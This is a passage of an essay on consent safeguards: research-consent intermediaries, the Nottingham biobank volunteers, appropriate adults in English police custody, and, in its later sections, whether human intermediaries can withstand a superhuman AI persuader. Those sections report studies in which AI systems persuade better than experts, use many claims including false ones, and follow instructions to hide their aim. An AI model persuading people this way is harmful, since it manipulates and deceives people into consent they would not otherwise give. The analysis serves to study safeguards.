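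For participants without a facilitator, the assistant playing the investigator then reread whatever they had misunderstood and gave them the test again, up to twice. Their average score rose from 12.3 to 14.6 out of 15, and 30 of the 36 people with schizophrenia ended with full marks. The questions were the same each time, so some of them may have learned the answers. The researchers had also excluded people with more serious cognitive impairment. But Palmer, Dunn and colleagues (2007) also found that repeating missed information improved understanding in every group they studied, including patients with bipolar disorder.

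The Florida experiment does not settle whether independence matters, because the facilitator worked for the researchers and the participants knew that nobody would give them the drug, so there was little pressure for her to relieve. A better experiment would take place in a real study, with a team member giving the explanation to half the participants and an outsider giving the same explanation, at the same length, to the rest. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that explaining, checking and explaining again improves understanding, and that the person doing it does not have to be independent.

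Independence may still matter when someone checks whether a person has understood the explanation, because a researcher under pressure to recruit has a reason to accept a vague answer. This supports having an outsider judge whether the explanation worked, much as the 1998 commission proposed, more than it supports having an outsider give the explanation or silently observe it.

Many researchers do not formally test understanding. Solomon, Mozersky and colleagues surveyed 1,284 US investigators and research coordinators for *Perceived barriers to assessing understanding and appreciation of informed consent* (2021). Their studies involved older people or people at risk of cognitive impairment. Of the 936 who had recently had an opportunity to use a validated test, only 44 per cent had done so even once in the past year. Others had not heard of such tests, did not know how to give one, or thought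 it would be a burden. The CATIE team found that their test took about 20 minutes once staff were used to it, and 30 per cent of investigators considered it a significant burden.

### Whether anyone decides differently

Better understanding seldom seems to reduce enrolment. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* found that enrolment stayed the same or rose in nearly every real study that reported recruitment. The review presents this as reassuring for investigators, and it should make them more willing to try to improve understanding. The finding is less encouraging for anyone who hopes an intermediary will free reluctant people to refuse. If many participants had been agreeing under pressure or through misunderstanding, a procedure that solved the problem should have led some of them to decline.

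Enrolment could stay level for other reasons. Some people who would have refused out of vague anxiety may agree once they understand the study, and offset those who now decline. Most of these interventions also did not address pressure, and a clearer form does not help a patient who is afraid of disappointing her oncologist.

The one exception on recruitment was the checklist for doctors treating cancer patients. The trial was small and dates from the 1980s, and its result may be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if some patients agree to research because they have not been told everything.

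Tests of understanding can also miss the mistake that matters most to the decision. Solomon and colleagues distinguish understanding information from appreciating how it applies to oneself. A patient may correctly answer that a computer assigns the drugs at random and still believe that her doctor will make sure she gets the right one. This is the therapeutic misconception, the failure to appreciate how research differs from ordinary care. She can pass the test and sign the form without having really considered what she is giving up.

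The argument for an independent educator is stronger for correcting the therapeutic misconception than for ordinary explanation, because a doctor who corrects it may lose a participant, while an outsider has no recruitment target. In the 1980s, Benson, Appelbaum and colleagues had a neutral educator explain research methods to psychiatric patients, but this does not seem to have settled the matter. Three decades later, Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Reducing therapeutic misconception* that there was still no effective intervention against the misconception, and that people still worried that correcting it would hurt recruitment. They set out to test a new explanation of trials that put the scientific purpose first, an approach that does not depend on who gives the explanation.

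So the experiments have largely not tested how a monitor's presence affects consent to research. A monitor might stop an investigator from playing down a risk or telling a hesitant patient that places are running out, but a quiz about the consent form would probably not detect either change. Researchers could record consent conversations with and without a monitor and compare how hard the investigator pushed. They could also telephone everyone a week later, including those who refused, and ask whether they had felt able to say no.

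### When former patients ask for consent

Since August 2012, trained independent volunteers have asked patients in five outpatient breast clinics in Nottingham, England, for consent to store their tissue in the Nottingham Health Science Biobank for research. According to *Biobanking from the patient perspective* (Mitchell, Geissler and colleagues, 2015), the first five volunteers had all had breast cancer or were partners of people who had.

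The biobank wrote to 200 members of the hospital's public involvement database, met 25 who were interested, and found nine who wanted to take consent. The volunteers signed confidentiality agreements, had criminal record checks and received honorary hospital contracts. Their training included role play and at least six supervised clinics, and an observer had to approve their work before they could complete it. The hospital gave them badges and parking permits and paid their travel expenses.

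Mitchell and colleagues report that patients and volunteers liked the arrangement and that consent rates rose. They do not say by how much, and they give no measure of what patients understood. One author worked for the biobank.

A former patient may explain the research better than a busy surgeon because she remembers being a patient in that clinic, probably knows which words are confusing, and may have more time. Patients who had refused because nobody explained what happens to leftover tissue would then have a good reason to agree.

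But patients might also agree because they trust her. A woman who has just learned that she may have cancer meets someone who has survived it and who asks for a small favour that could help other women. She may say yes without taking in much about who will use the tissue or for how long. This can be reasonable, since a former patient's willingness to work for the biobank is some evidence that it is trustworthy. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* makes the similar point that trust and honesty may matter more than comprehension to some participants. Still, such trust would raise consent rates just as much if the biobank were hiding something.

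Another possible explanation is that the volunteers asked more people. The biobank aims to approach every patient at their first hospital visit, and busy clinical staff presumably missed some. If the biobank measured consent as a share of all patients seen, not just those asked, the rate could rise without anyone becoming more likely to agree.

The volunteers were also working towards the biobank's goal. Its invitation to them described consent procedures that would "encourage improved donation activity". They had independent experience of the illness, but in the clinic they were the ones asking for consent, and the arrangement provided no one else to help a patient who wanted to refuse. This may be acceptable for leftover tissue, because the physical risk to the donor is negligible. It would be harder to defend in a trial of a toxic drug, where a survivor's encouragement could lead a patient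 to accept a serious risk she had not thought about.

The biobank could test fairly cheaply which explanation is right. Volunteers and nurses could approach patients on alternate days with the same information. The biobank would count everyone approached and ask each patient afterwards what it may do with the tissue and whether she can change her mind. If the volunteers' patients agreed more often but understood no more, the volunteers would mainly be more persuasive than the nurses.

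## Who gets an intermediary, who chooses them and whom they serve

The Nottingham biobank chose and trained the volunteers who asked its patients for consent. Police in England and Wales have a similar influence over appropriate adults, because a custody officer decides whether an adult suspect needs one and often whom to call. If the officer does not treat the suspect as vulnerable, the suspect does not get an appropriate adult. Even when one is called, they may not help much if they think their job is to get the suspect to cooperate.

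### How many suspects get an appropriate adult

The Home Office's *Police custody and pre-charge bail, year ending March 2025* (2026) reports that police forces recorded about 10 per cent of detained adults as vulnerable. They called an appropriate adult for 87 per cent of these adults and for 96 per cent of detained children. An appropriate adult attended for 81 per cent of the vulnerable adults and 87 per cent of the children.

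These figures probably make coverage of adults look better than it is, because the rates for calls and attendance leave out anyone whose vulnerability the police missed. The Home Office also counts a suspect as vulnerable if an appropriate adult came, even if nobody recorded a vulnerability, so those cases automatically count as successes. The figures can also make coverage look worse than it is, because custody officers sometimes record a call only in a written log that forces cannot easily search, and some suspects go to hospital before an appropriate adult is needed. The figures for calls and attendance come from different groups of forces, so the gap between 87 and 81 per cent does not show how many appropriate adults failed to turn up.

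In the thirteen forces with usable data on waiting times, three-quarters of vulnerable adults and nearly two-thirds of children had an appropriate adult with them on arrival or within an hour of the call. But about one child in nine waited more than six hours.

It is much harder to know how many adults should have had an appropriate adult. Using freedom of information requests, Bath and Dehaghani (2020) found in *There to Help 3* that police recorded a need for one in 6.2 per cent of adult detentions in 2018/19. In earlier research, clinicians who interviewed adults in police custody found that 39 per cent had a mental disorder. About 26 per cent had psychosis, major depression or an intellectual disability, or lacked the capacity to consent to the research. Nobody has measured how many detained adults meet Code C's definition of vulnerability, and some people with a disorder would cope well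 in an interview, but the gap between 6 and 39 per cent is probably too wide for that to explain all of it. The more recent figure of 10 per cent may reflect some improvement, but forces have also changed how they count.

Bath and Dehaghani estimated that police failed to record a need in between 159,718 and 384,012 detentions and voluntary interviews a year. The upper figure seems to be a mistake, because it equals 39 per cent of all detentions and voluntary interviews, including those where police did record a need. Subtracting those leaves about 327,000. Bath runs the National Appropriate Adult Network, which has an interest in showing unmet demand. But some forces recorded a need in 0.1 per cent of adult detentions and others in as many as 25.2 per cent, and differences in how many suspects are vulnerable surely can't explain a gap that large.

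In one force, the monthly rate fell from 39 to 13 per cent within a year. Bath and Dehaghani attribute this to court decisions, access to appropriate adults and how the force interpreted changes to Code C. An earlier report in the same series found that police were about five times as likely to identify a vulnerable adult and secure an appropriate adult where an organised scheme existed. Local authorities have a legal duty to provide appropriate adults for children, but nobody has an equivalent duty for adults. If police record less need where appropriate adults are scarce, funding schemes according to recorded need would give the least money to the areas with the worst shortages.

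### Why officers do not call one

Dehaghani (2016), in *He's Just Not That Vulnerable*, found that when custody officers did not call an appropriate adult for a suspect who was ill, they had often noticed the illness. She watched officers book in suspects at a large English custody suite in the winter of 2014–15, then interviewed 15 of the officers. Code C at that time required an appropriate adult for anyone who had a mental disorder or might not understand the questions.

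Eight of the officers said that depression alone was not enough reason to call an appropriate adult, and ten said the same might be true of schizophrenia. Ten considered whether the suspect was on medication or managing the illness. They mostly wanted to know whether the suspect seemed normal and understood what was happening. One man arrested for criminal damage told the officer that he was anxious, had bipolar disorder and was in touch with disability services. The officer consulted a healthcare professional, who replied, "I'm happy that he doesn't need an appropriate adult, if you're happy". Each could defer to the other, and no appropriate adult came. *The inappropriate adult* describes a similar muddle, in which custody officers and police doctors confused the need for an appropriate adult with fitness to plead, the ability to take part in a trial.

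The officers have a partial defence, because the old definition was confusing and the one introduced in 2018 is closer to what they were already doing, since a diagnosis no longer triggers the safeguard automatically. But the current test also covers people who readily go along with suggestions, and an officer reassured by a calm, articulate suspect may miss this. Aspinall, whose conviction the Court of Appeal overturned, had seemed lucid too. Bath and Dehaghani found that the new definition made almost no difference to how often police recorded a need for the safeguard. This suggests that officers' habits matter more than the wording, although the data covered only the definition's first eight months.

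The underlying difficulty is that the party seeking consent also decides whether the safeguard applies. A custody officer is separate from the investigation but works for the same force, and calling an appropriate adult takes time and money. Officers told Dehaghani that an appropriate adult could help suspects understand the questions and get them to talk about medical conditions they had not disclosed. These are good reasons to call one, but they give officers more reason to do so for suspects who are difficult to interview than for those who cooperate too readily.

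For voluntary interviews, the investigating officer decides whether an appropriate adult is needed, so the decision is even less independent of the questioning than it is in custody. Police recorded a need in 3.5 per cent of these interviews, a little over half the rate in custody. The people interviewed may have been less vulnerable, and 30 of the 44 forces could not supply any figures. Other bodies that question people may keep worse records. The Department for Work and Pensions, which carries out fraud investigations under PACE, told Bath and Dehaghani that it had conducted about 32,000 investigations that year but could not say how many had involved an appropriate adult.

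Removing the officer's discretion seems to work for children. One officer complained to Dehaghani that some juveniles did not really need anybody with them but "we have no discretion on that". Another said that the force's rule book required an appropriate adult for every autistic suspect, however mild the condition. The UK's rules on living organ donation are similar. An independent assessor normally sees every donor, so surgeons do not have to guess which ones are under pressure.

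However, automatically providing an appropriate adult for every adult suspect with a mental disorder would be expensive. If the 39 per cent figure still holds, police would need about four times as many appropriate adults as they would for the 10 per cent of adult suspects they now identify. Until schemes had recruited enough, suspects would spend longer in cells waiting for an appropriate adult, and some might not want one.

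Another option is to let someone outside the police decide whether a detainee needs an appropriate adult. Liaison and diversion services, which the NHS runs in England, already look for vulnerable people in custody. Police forces with such a service recorded a need for an appropriate adult in 6.7 per cent of adult detentions on average, compared with 2.7 per cent in forces without one. But in 2018/19 these services worked with 55,301 adults who had no appropriate adult, and 68 per cent of them had at least one mental health issue. Service staff can advise the custody officer, but the officer still decides. Letting staff require an appropriate adult would be a bigger change than training officers to use another checklist, and probably a more effective one.

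### Where the protection is lost

A rough calculation shows how losses at different stages combine. Suppose that the 39 per cent of detained adults with a mental disorder all need an appropriate adult, and that the 10 per cent whom police identify all belong to this group. Police then identify 10 out of every 39 people who need one. An appropriate adult attends for 81 per cent of those. Finally, Farrugia and Gabbert's count of missed interventions implies that appropriate adults act on 1.04 of every 8.52 occasions when the guidance calls for it. Multiplying the three gives:

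10/39 × 0.81 × 1.04/8.52 ≈ 0.025

On these assumptions, an appropriate adult acts on about 2.5 per cent of the occasions when a suspect who needs one should get help. The table shows how that figure would change if one stage worked perfectly and the other two stayed the same.

| Stage | Current rate | Overall result if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Police identify the person | 26% | 9.9% |
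| An appropriate adult attends | 81% | 3.1% |
| The appropriate adult acts when the guidance calls for it | 12% | 21% |

The 2.5 per cent is not an estimate of how often appropriate adults protect people, because the rates behind it come from clinical interviews, national police statistics and 27 interviews about very serious offences, and a rate from one group may not apply to the others. Also, not everyone with a disorder needs an appropriate adult. If only 20 per cent of detained adults needed one, police would be identifying half of them, and the result would be about 5 per cent. The calculation also leaves out any effect of the appropriate adult's presence and anything they do outside the interview, such as asking for a solicitor.

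The smallest loss is at attendance, although services have mostly measured how quickly an appropriate adult arrives. The other two losses occur when police do not identify a vulnerable suspect and when the appropriate adult does not intervene. Which of these matters more depends on whether presence alone protects suspects, which is disputed. If it does, intervention hardly matters, and most of the loss occurs because police do not identify the person. If a silent appropriate adult does little good, identifying more vulnerable suspects will achieve little until appropriate adults start to intervene.

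### Whose side the appropriate adult is on

Two cases show how loosely the courts have defined who is suitable to be an appropriate adult. In *DPP v Blake* (1989), the court held that a young suspect's estranged parent could not fill the role and that a social worker should act instead. Dehaghani (2020), in *Defining the “Appropriate” in “Appropriate Adult”*, takes the case to mean that the suspect must have empathy with the appropriate adult. But in *R v Jefferson* (1993), the Court of Appeal accepted an appropriate adult who had criticised and contradicted the suspect during the interview. Dehaghani thinks the two decisions are inconsistent.

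*Blake* and *Jefferson* can be reconciled, because *Blake* concerned the relationship before the interview and *Jefferson* concerned the appropriate adult's conduct during it. A court could also reasonably worry that banning appropriate adults from ever contradicting a suspect would stop a mother from correcting a date. But for a fifteen-year-old facing two police officers, a father who joins in the questioning may be worse than one who hardly knows him. After *Jefferson*, a suspect cannot assume that a court will find a father unsuitable for joining in.

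People in the role also disagree about whose side they should take. Kemp and Hodgson found that workers from youth offending teams placed themselves "firmly on the side of the juvenile", while volunteers thought they were there to protect the police as well as look after the young person. This is a little surprising, since youth offending teams also have a duty to prevent crime.

### Parents who want their child to cooperate

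Parents are usually loyal to their children but do not necessarily want them to stay silent. Grisso and Ring (1979), in *Parents' Attitudes Toward Juveniles' Rights in Interrogation*, asked American parents what they would tell a son arrested for robbery. A third would have advised him to confess. Many of those who recommended silence seemed to mean only until they could arrive and help him explain what he had done.

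Grisso and Ring also cite a study of 390 real interrogations at which parents were present. Only about a third of the parents gave any advice. Of those who did, 60 per cent told the child to give up the rights to silence and a lawyer, and about 16 per cent told the child to keep them. In a separate random sample of juvenile interrogations, 90 per cent of the young people gave police the information they asked for, whether or not a parent was there. This is evidence that a parent's presence made no difference, at least for American parents in the 1970s, but it is weak because police may have been more likely to involve parents in some kinds of case than in others.

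Parents studied more recently do not seem much better prepared. In *Parents’ knowledge and attitudes about youths’ interrogation rights*, Cleary and Warner (2017) asked 294 parents in Virginia 16 yes-or-no questions about how police may question young people. The parents averaged 7.8 correct answers, about as many as by guessing. But they were not simply guessing, since 90 per cent knew that a young person can stop answering at any time and only 23 per cent knew that police may lie. The second figure is far below the 62 per cent in the larger survey that Cleary cites elsewhere, so parents' knowledge may vary a good deal from place to place.

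When asked about a young person whom police had arrested, 77 per cent of parents knew about the right to silence, but only 57 per cent did when the young person had been brought to the station by a parent. Some parents apparently thought, wrongly, that by bringing a child in they had given up the child's right to refuse.

Parents may have understandable reasons for urging a child to cooperate, such as wanting the child to take responsibility or to come home that evening. In a minor case an early admission can sometimes spare the child a prosecution, but a parent who does not know the evidence or the law is badly placed to judge when it will. The parents in Cleary and Warner's survey strongly supported a young person's right to have a lawyer or parent present, but were much less keen on letting young people make these decisions themselves. A parent with those views might help by insisting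 on a lawyer, but might also insist that the child confess.

### Whom officers prefer and who pays

Pierpoint's research indicates that police officers would rather work with trained professionals than with other appropriate adults. In interviews for *Police Officers' Perceptions of the Appropriate Adult Role*, 15 serving and retired officers complained about access to appropriate adults and about parents' emotional involvement. Officers may prefer professionals because professionals do the job better or cause less trouble, but the interviews cannot show which. A parent who gets upset may be disrupting a fair interview, or may be reacting to a problem that nobody else has noticed, such as the child's exhaustion.

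Convenience also affects the choice. Bath told Dehaghani that some police use parents when the local scheme is slow to respond, but not when it is prompt. Whether a suspect gets a parent or a trained volunteer may therefore depend on how quickly the scheme responds.

Many appropriate adults also depend on police funding. Any funding for vulnerable adults' schemes comes from local authorities or police budgets. Code C bars police employees and contractors from acting as appropriate adults, but it does not bar the police from funding the schemes. A manager who wants the funding to continue has a reason to discourage appropriate adults from annoying officers, and the police can meet the requirement with one who stays silent. Research subject advocates were in a similar position when they answered to the person whose grant paid for their centre.

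Dehaghani raises the problem of independence but does not report that police-funded appropriate adults intervene less. Researchers could check this by comparing missed interventions in areas with different funding. They could also study forces where an agency stations appropriate adults in the custody suite at busy times. This arrangement should shorten waits, but an appropriate adult who works every Friday night with the same officers may find it awkward to complain about them to an inspector.

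The rules for guarantors offer another model, because the wife chooses her own solicitor. A suspect in a police cell has less time to choose and may not know anyone suitable, but could at least be asked whether they object to the person on offer. Asking this would have exposed the problem in *Blake* before the interview began.

### Relatives or trained strangers

Medford and colleagues found that relatives spoke more than other appropriate adults, both when it was appropriate and when it was not. This fits the idea that relatives care more about the outcome and know less about the role. Medford and colleagues also linked an appropriate adult's presence to benefits such as gentler questioning and a more active lawyer, but according to Dehaghani, these benefits did not appear when a family member attended for a child. Perhaps officers and lawyers worry less about what a parent will notice.

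Trained strangers also have drawbacks. *The Performance of Volunteer Appropriate Adults*, Pierpoint's survey of volunteers, found that those who contributed to an interview did so as the role intended. She did not regard the results as conclusive, and this finding does not cover the times when volunteers should have intervened but did not. Dehaghani describes volunteers as typically older and more affluent than the suspects, often with little previous contact with the police, and reports that many appropriate adults used to work for the police or elsewhere in criminal justice. She suggests that paying them could bring in younger people from poorer areas, who might understand suspects better. She also cites research in which professionals were more likely to contribute than non-professionals.

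On this evidence, a trained stranger is better at objecting to unfair questions and getting a lawyer, as long as the police do not control who it is. Relatives are better at recognising that a suspect is confused or frightened, and some suspects badly want them there. A vulnerable suspect could have both. The trained person would see the suspect alone first, ask whether they want a relative in the room, and learn from the relative how the suspect behaves when they do not understand. This would cost more than sending one person, and a suspect might be afraid to turn down a parent who is waiting outside. The trained person could tell the parent that keeping them out was the trained person's own decision, much as a transplant hospital can tell a family that a reluctant donor is not a candidate.

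## The case that human intermediaries cannot keep up with a superhuman persuader

Training intermediaries and stopping the asker from choosing them should help when the asker is human, but pessimists expect much less benefit if the asker is a superhuman persuader. They think the intermediary would lose any argument with it, lack time to check its claims, and probably find it persuasive too, and could attend only a small share of its conversations.

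Burtell and Woodside made an early version of this case in *Artificial Influence* (2023). They pointed out that an AI system can produce many possible replies and send the most persuasive one, that it never gets tired, and that its conversations often cost less than a human's. They thought AI might be better than humans at police interrogation, for example, because interrogation requires prolonged conversation. They also gave reasons why AI might be less persuasive than a human, such as its lack of a body and first-hand experience, both of which an appropriate adult sitting beside a suspect has.

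### Expert humans against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Software randomly matched each person with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten UK policies, and people rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

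The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament and debaters from world championships. The experts could research the issues beforehand, practised on real people and competed for £1,000 bonuses. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the elite debaters, or 6.0 points further when the estimate used only the experiment the debaters took part in. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at important moments. After coaching, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

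None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in these two experiments exceeded the AI's effect. This is not conclusive, because the elite debaters averaged only about 18 conversations each before coaching, too few to measure one person's skill precisely. But when the researchers modeled skill among those debaters, they found no real variation, so there is no sign that the estimates missed an exceptional one.

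AI was also more persuasive than experienced professionals. In the third experiment, it beat 19 canvassers by 5.9 points, although the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work. In the fourth, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control conversation did, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

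Warmth may not help an intermediary succeed where facts fail. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. In the donation experiment, people also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

An intermediary who is less persuasive than AI could still be useful. Nobody in these experiments heard both sides, so the following estimate assumes, for simplicity, that opposing arguments cancel out point for point. AI moved people by 13.9 points on average in the first two experiments. A debater 4.6 points weaker would reverse 9.3 of those points, and someone as persuasive as the canvassers would reverse about half. But most intermediaries are not there to argue. A living donor advocate does not advise on whether to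 donate, and appropriate adults mostly stay silent even when they should speak under the guidance.

### Too many claims to check

Much of AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed in some conversations, at 55 words and 92 seconds a message, it only tied with the coached debaters.

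The restriction also cut the number of factual claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of claims is therefore the most likely explanation, but the experiments do not prove it, because this is a correlation and the restriction changed length and speed together.

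False claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the other party had made things up. An intermediary therefore cannot count on the person whose consent is sought to notice false claims.

An intermediary would take too long to check the claims for the person being asked to consent. If each claim took two minutes to check, 37 claims would take 74 minutes, but the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes.

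Two minutes is an assumption, but it is close to what researchers have measured. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge claims deliberately written to be hard to verify. Those who read relevant Wikipedia passages took 2.53 minutes per claim, and those who read a ChatGPT explanation took 1.01. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people using several checking tools averaged 6.0 verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes each, including time spent choosing what to check.

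| Basis for the checking speed | Minutes per claim | Time to check 37 claims | Claims checked in 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an AI explanation (Si and colleagues) | 1.01 | 37 minutes | 13 |
| Assumption used above | 2 | 74 minutes | 7 |
| Reading retrieved passages (Si and colleagues) | 2.53 | 94 minutes | 5 |
| Using several checking tools (*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*) | 4.05 | 150 minutes | 3 |

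Even the fastest method leaves most of the claims unchecked when the conversation ends. It is also risky because people trusted the AI's explanations too much. When an explanation was wrong, they judged 35 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 49 per cent for people without help. The explanations came from a 2023 model. Current models should make fewer mistakes, but people may be just as bad at spotting the ones that remain.

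An intermediary may not need to check everything. For a loan guarantee, they could check the three or four facts that matter most, such as whether the lender can take the house, and ignore the other 33 claims. Those facts are in the documents. This works if the person's decision depends on those facts. However, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making many claims may work because one of them happens to appeal to the listener. The intermediary would not know in advance which one. Checking a persuader's claims also does not reveal what it left out, such as the monkey deaths that the consent form in Jesse Gelsinger's trial did not mention.

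### Why a second listener is not an independent check

Two people are harder to fool than one only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 per cent of misleading pitches fool the person asked and 40 per cent would fool the intermediary. If their mistakes are unrelated, 16 per cent of the pitches fool both (0.4 × 0.4). If the same pitches fool both, the figure is 40 per cent, and the intermediary has caught nothing. The person asked may even be worse off, because the intermediary's agreement is reassuring.

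Human askers can also persuade the intermediary along with the vulnerable person. The American father heard the same pitch as his son, believed the detectives' promise to send the boy home, and urged him to go along with it. But a superhuman persuader would probably make the intermediary's mistakes more like the vulnerable person's. AI's advantage over humans held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, so its methods seem to work on most kinds of people, presumably including those who become intermediaries. A system that chooses among many possible replies could also pick the one most likely to satisfy both people.

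An intermediary who attends many sessions might learn when to distrust the system. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. American students answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four of these discussions, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

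In one experiment, the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. In two smaller experiments, it was one the student was unsure about. The table shows how often the assistant changed the student's answer to the fifth question.

| Student's confidence | Feedback | Assistant had been right every time | Assistant had been wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|
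| Very confident | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Very confident | No | 38% | 48% |
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |

Without feedback, students trusted an assistant that had always been wrong about as much as one that had always been right (the difference between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be chance). Feedback helped a lot, but the assistant still persuaded 61 per cent of unsure students after they had seen it get all four answers wrong.

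Students without feedback often resisted a particular false claim, but this did not make them more sceptical of the assistant afterwards. An intermediary who catches one false statement may likewise go on to believe the next. Even students who realised the assistant was unreliable could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. An intermediary should respond very differently in those two cases.

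Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, although those who liked thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. If this is true of intermediaries, schemes should recruit people willing to work through an argument, and not assume that a nurse or a lawyer will be hard to persuade.

The students had little reason to be wary. They earned nothing for correct answers, presumably few of them cared much about the questions, and the researchers introduced the assistant as an "advisor", though they warned that it might not always be correct. An intermediary would have more reason to be wary, because they would know that the system's goal was to get the person to consent.

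Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, provide the closest evidence on how much that knowledge helps. In their experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved support by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among people who saw a label saying it was AI, which nearly everyone had realised anyway. Support moved by only 6.3 points in a third group, who also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. A forewarned intermediary would therefore probably be harder to persuade, but not immune. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect of such notices may weaken as people get used to them, and an intermediary would see them every working day.

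*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment in which people chose a book from a selection that included sponsored titles. With ordinary search, 22 per cent chose a sponsored book. When an AI promoted those books in conversation, 61 per cent did, and explicit warnings and labels reduced this only to 55.5 per cent.

An organised scheme could give its intermediaries feedback similar to what helped the students. The person asked may face such a request only once, but a scheme that handles thousands of requests could record which systems' claims turned out to be false. But the truth often comes out late or not at all. A guarantor may not discover for years that the lender's forecast was wrong, and a suspect who confesses never learns what would have happened if they had stayed silent.

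### How many intermediaries it would take

Even if intermediaries could resist a superhuman persuader, there would have to be enough of them. If a million people used an AI system and each got one serious request a month, intermediaries spending 30 minutes on each request would work 500,000 hours a month. That would take about 3,100 full-time staff, each working 160 hours a month. Spending another 74 minutes per request to check claims would raise the number to about 10,800. Jones and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week. At one request a month and 30 minutes per request, 700 million people would need about 2.2 million staff.

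The assumption of one serious request a month is the easiest to challenge. Few people consider guaranteeing a loan or joining a clinical trial more than a handful of times in their lives. At one request a year, a million users would need about 260 staff, or 26 if only the most vulnerable tenth had an intermediary. A country that already trains appropriate adults and donor advocates could provide that many.

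The pessimists' best answer is that people will get more requests once asking takes almost no effort. Burtell and Woodside contrast a doctor, who may see a patient every few months, with an AI that can get in touch as often as is most effective. A lender or research recruiter could use such an AI to hold twenty friendly conversations with someone before the final request, and an intermediary who attended only that request would miss them.

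If only vulnerable people get an intermediary, somebody has to identify them, and custody officers seem to miss most of the adults who need one. Intermediaries can also take hours to arrive, as they do for some children in police custody, and an AI system that can reply in a second has plenty of time to persuade the person who is waiting.

### How far the evidence reaches

Hackenburg and colleagues studied only text conversations, which suit a fast writer. They also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers or typing while waiting for a reply. AI's speed advantage should shrink when requests are spoken, because a system that talks to a patient at a normal 150 words a minute needs about two minutes to deliver 294 words. Face-to-face contact may also help a human, although the researchers cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

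No third party attended any of the conversations, so the experiments cannot show whether an intermediary would restrain the persuader or steady the person being asked. An intermediary may restrain an AI system less than a human. Officers may behave better in front of an appropriate adult because they fear a complaint, but Burtell and Woodside point out that AI systems lack human reputational concerns. The company operating the system has such concerns, but it may never learn what happened in a particular conversation.

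The participants were paid volunteers, and the researchers did not select them for vulnerability. People who readily go along with suggestions might be easier for AI to persuade than these volunteers were. But the volunteers had agreed to a conversation, whereas many people approached by a lender's chatbot would close the window. The volunteers and persuaders were also strangers to each other. A mother who has known her son for 19 years may have an influence over him that neither a debater nor an AI could match.

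Most of the experiments also measured opinions, and people give up nothing by supporting a policy a little more strongly. The donations were real, but nobody could give more than a £1 bonus. The experiment on books involved a choice, but nobody would need an advocate for it. Nobody has tested whether AI is better than a surgeon at getting someone to give up a kidney, or better than a detective at getting a confession. Even on policies, AI converted only 48 per cent of the people who began opposed, with nobody there to argue the other side. If the same were true of consent, about half of those inclined to refuse would still refuse without any help, although a hospital or a lender would consider a 48 per cent success rate with reluctant people extraordinary.

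AI's effect on opinions also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the policy experiments after a median of ten months, and 2,782 rated the policies again. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

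The fading of the AI's persuasive effect is more reassuring about elections than about consent. A voter who stops supporting a policy can vote against it, but a woman who guarantees her husband's loan soon after hearing the AI's arguments is still liable once their effect has faded. The fading would help her only if she could wait before signing. The follow-up does not show how quickly the effect faded, so a week's delay might remove most of it or hardly any.

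## The case for a human who controls the procedure instead of answering the argument

Defenders of human intermediaries can accept that a superhuman persuader would win any argument. If a request cannot go ahead without the intermediary's approval, the intermediary can still protect someone the asker has completely convinced.

A fraud in 2018 illustrates this, though the persuader was human. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), a caller who claimed to work for the financial regulator convinced Fiona and Robin Philipp that they had to move their savings to "safe accounts". On 5 March a detective visited and told them she believed they were victims of a fraud, but the caller had persuaded them not to cooperate with the police. They then sent £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates in two transfers. Barclays phoned Mrs Philipp before each transfer, and she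 confirmed both.

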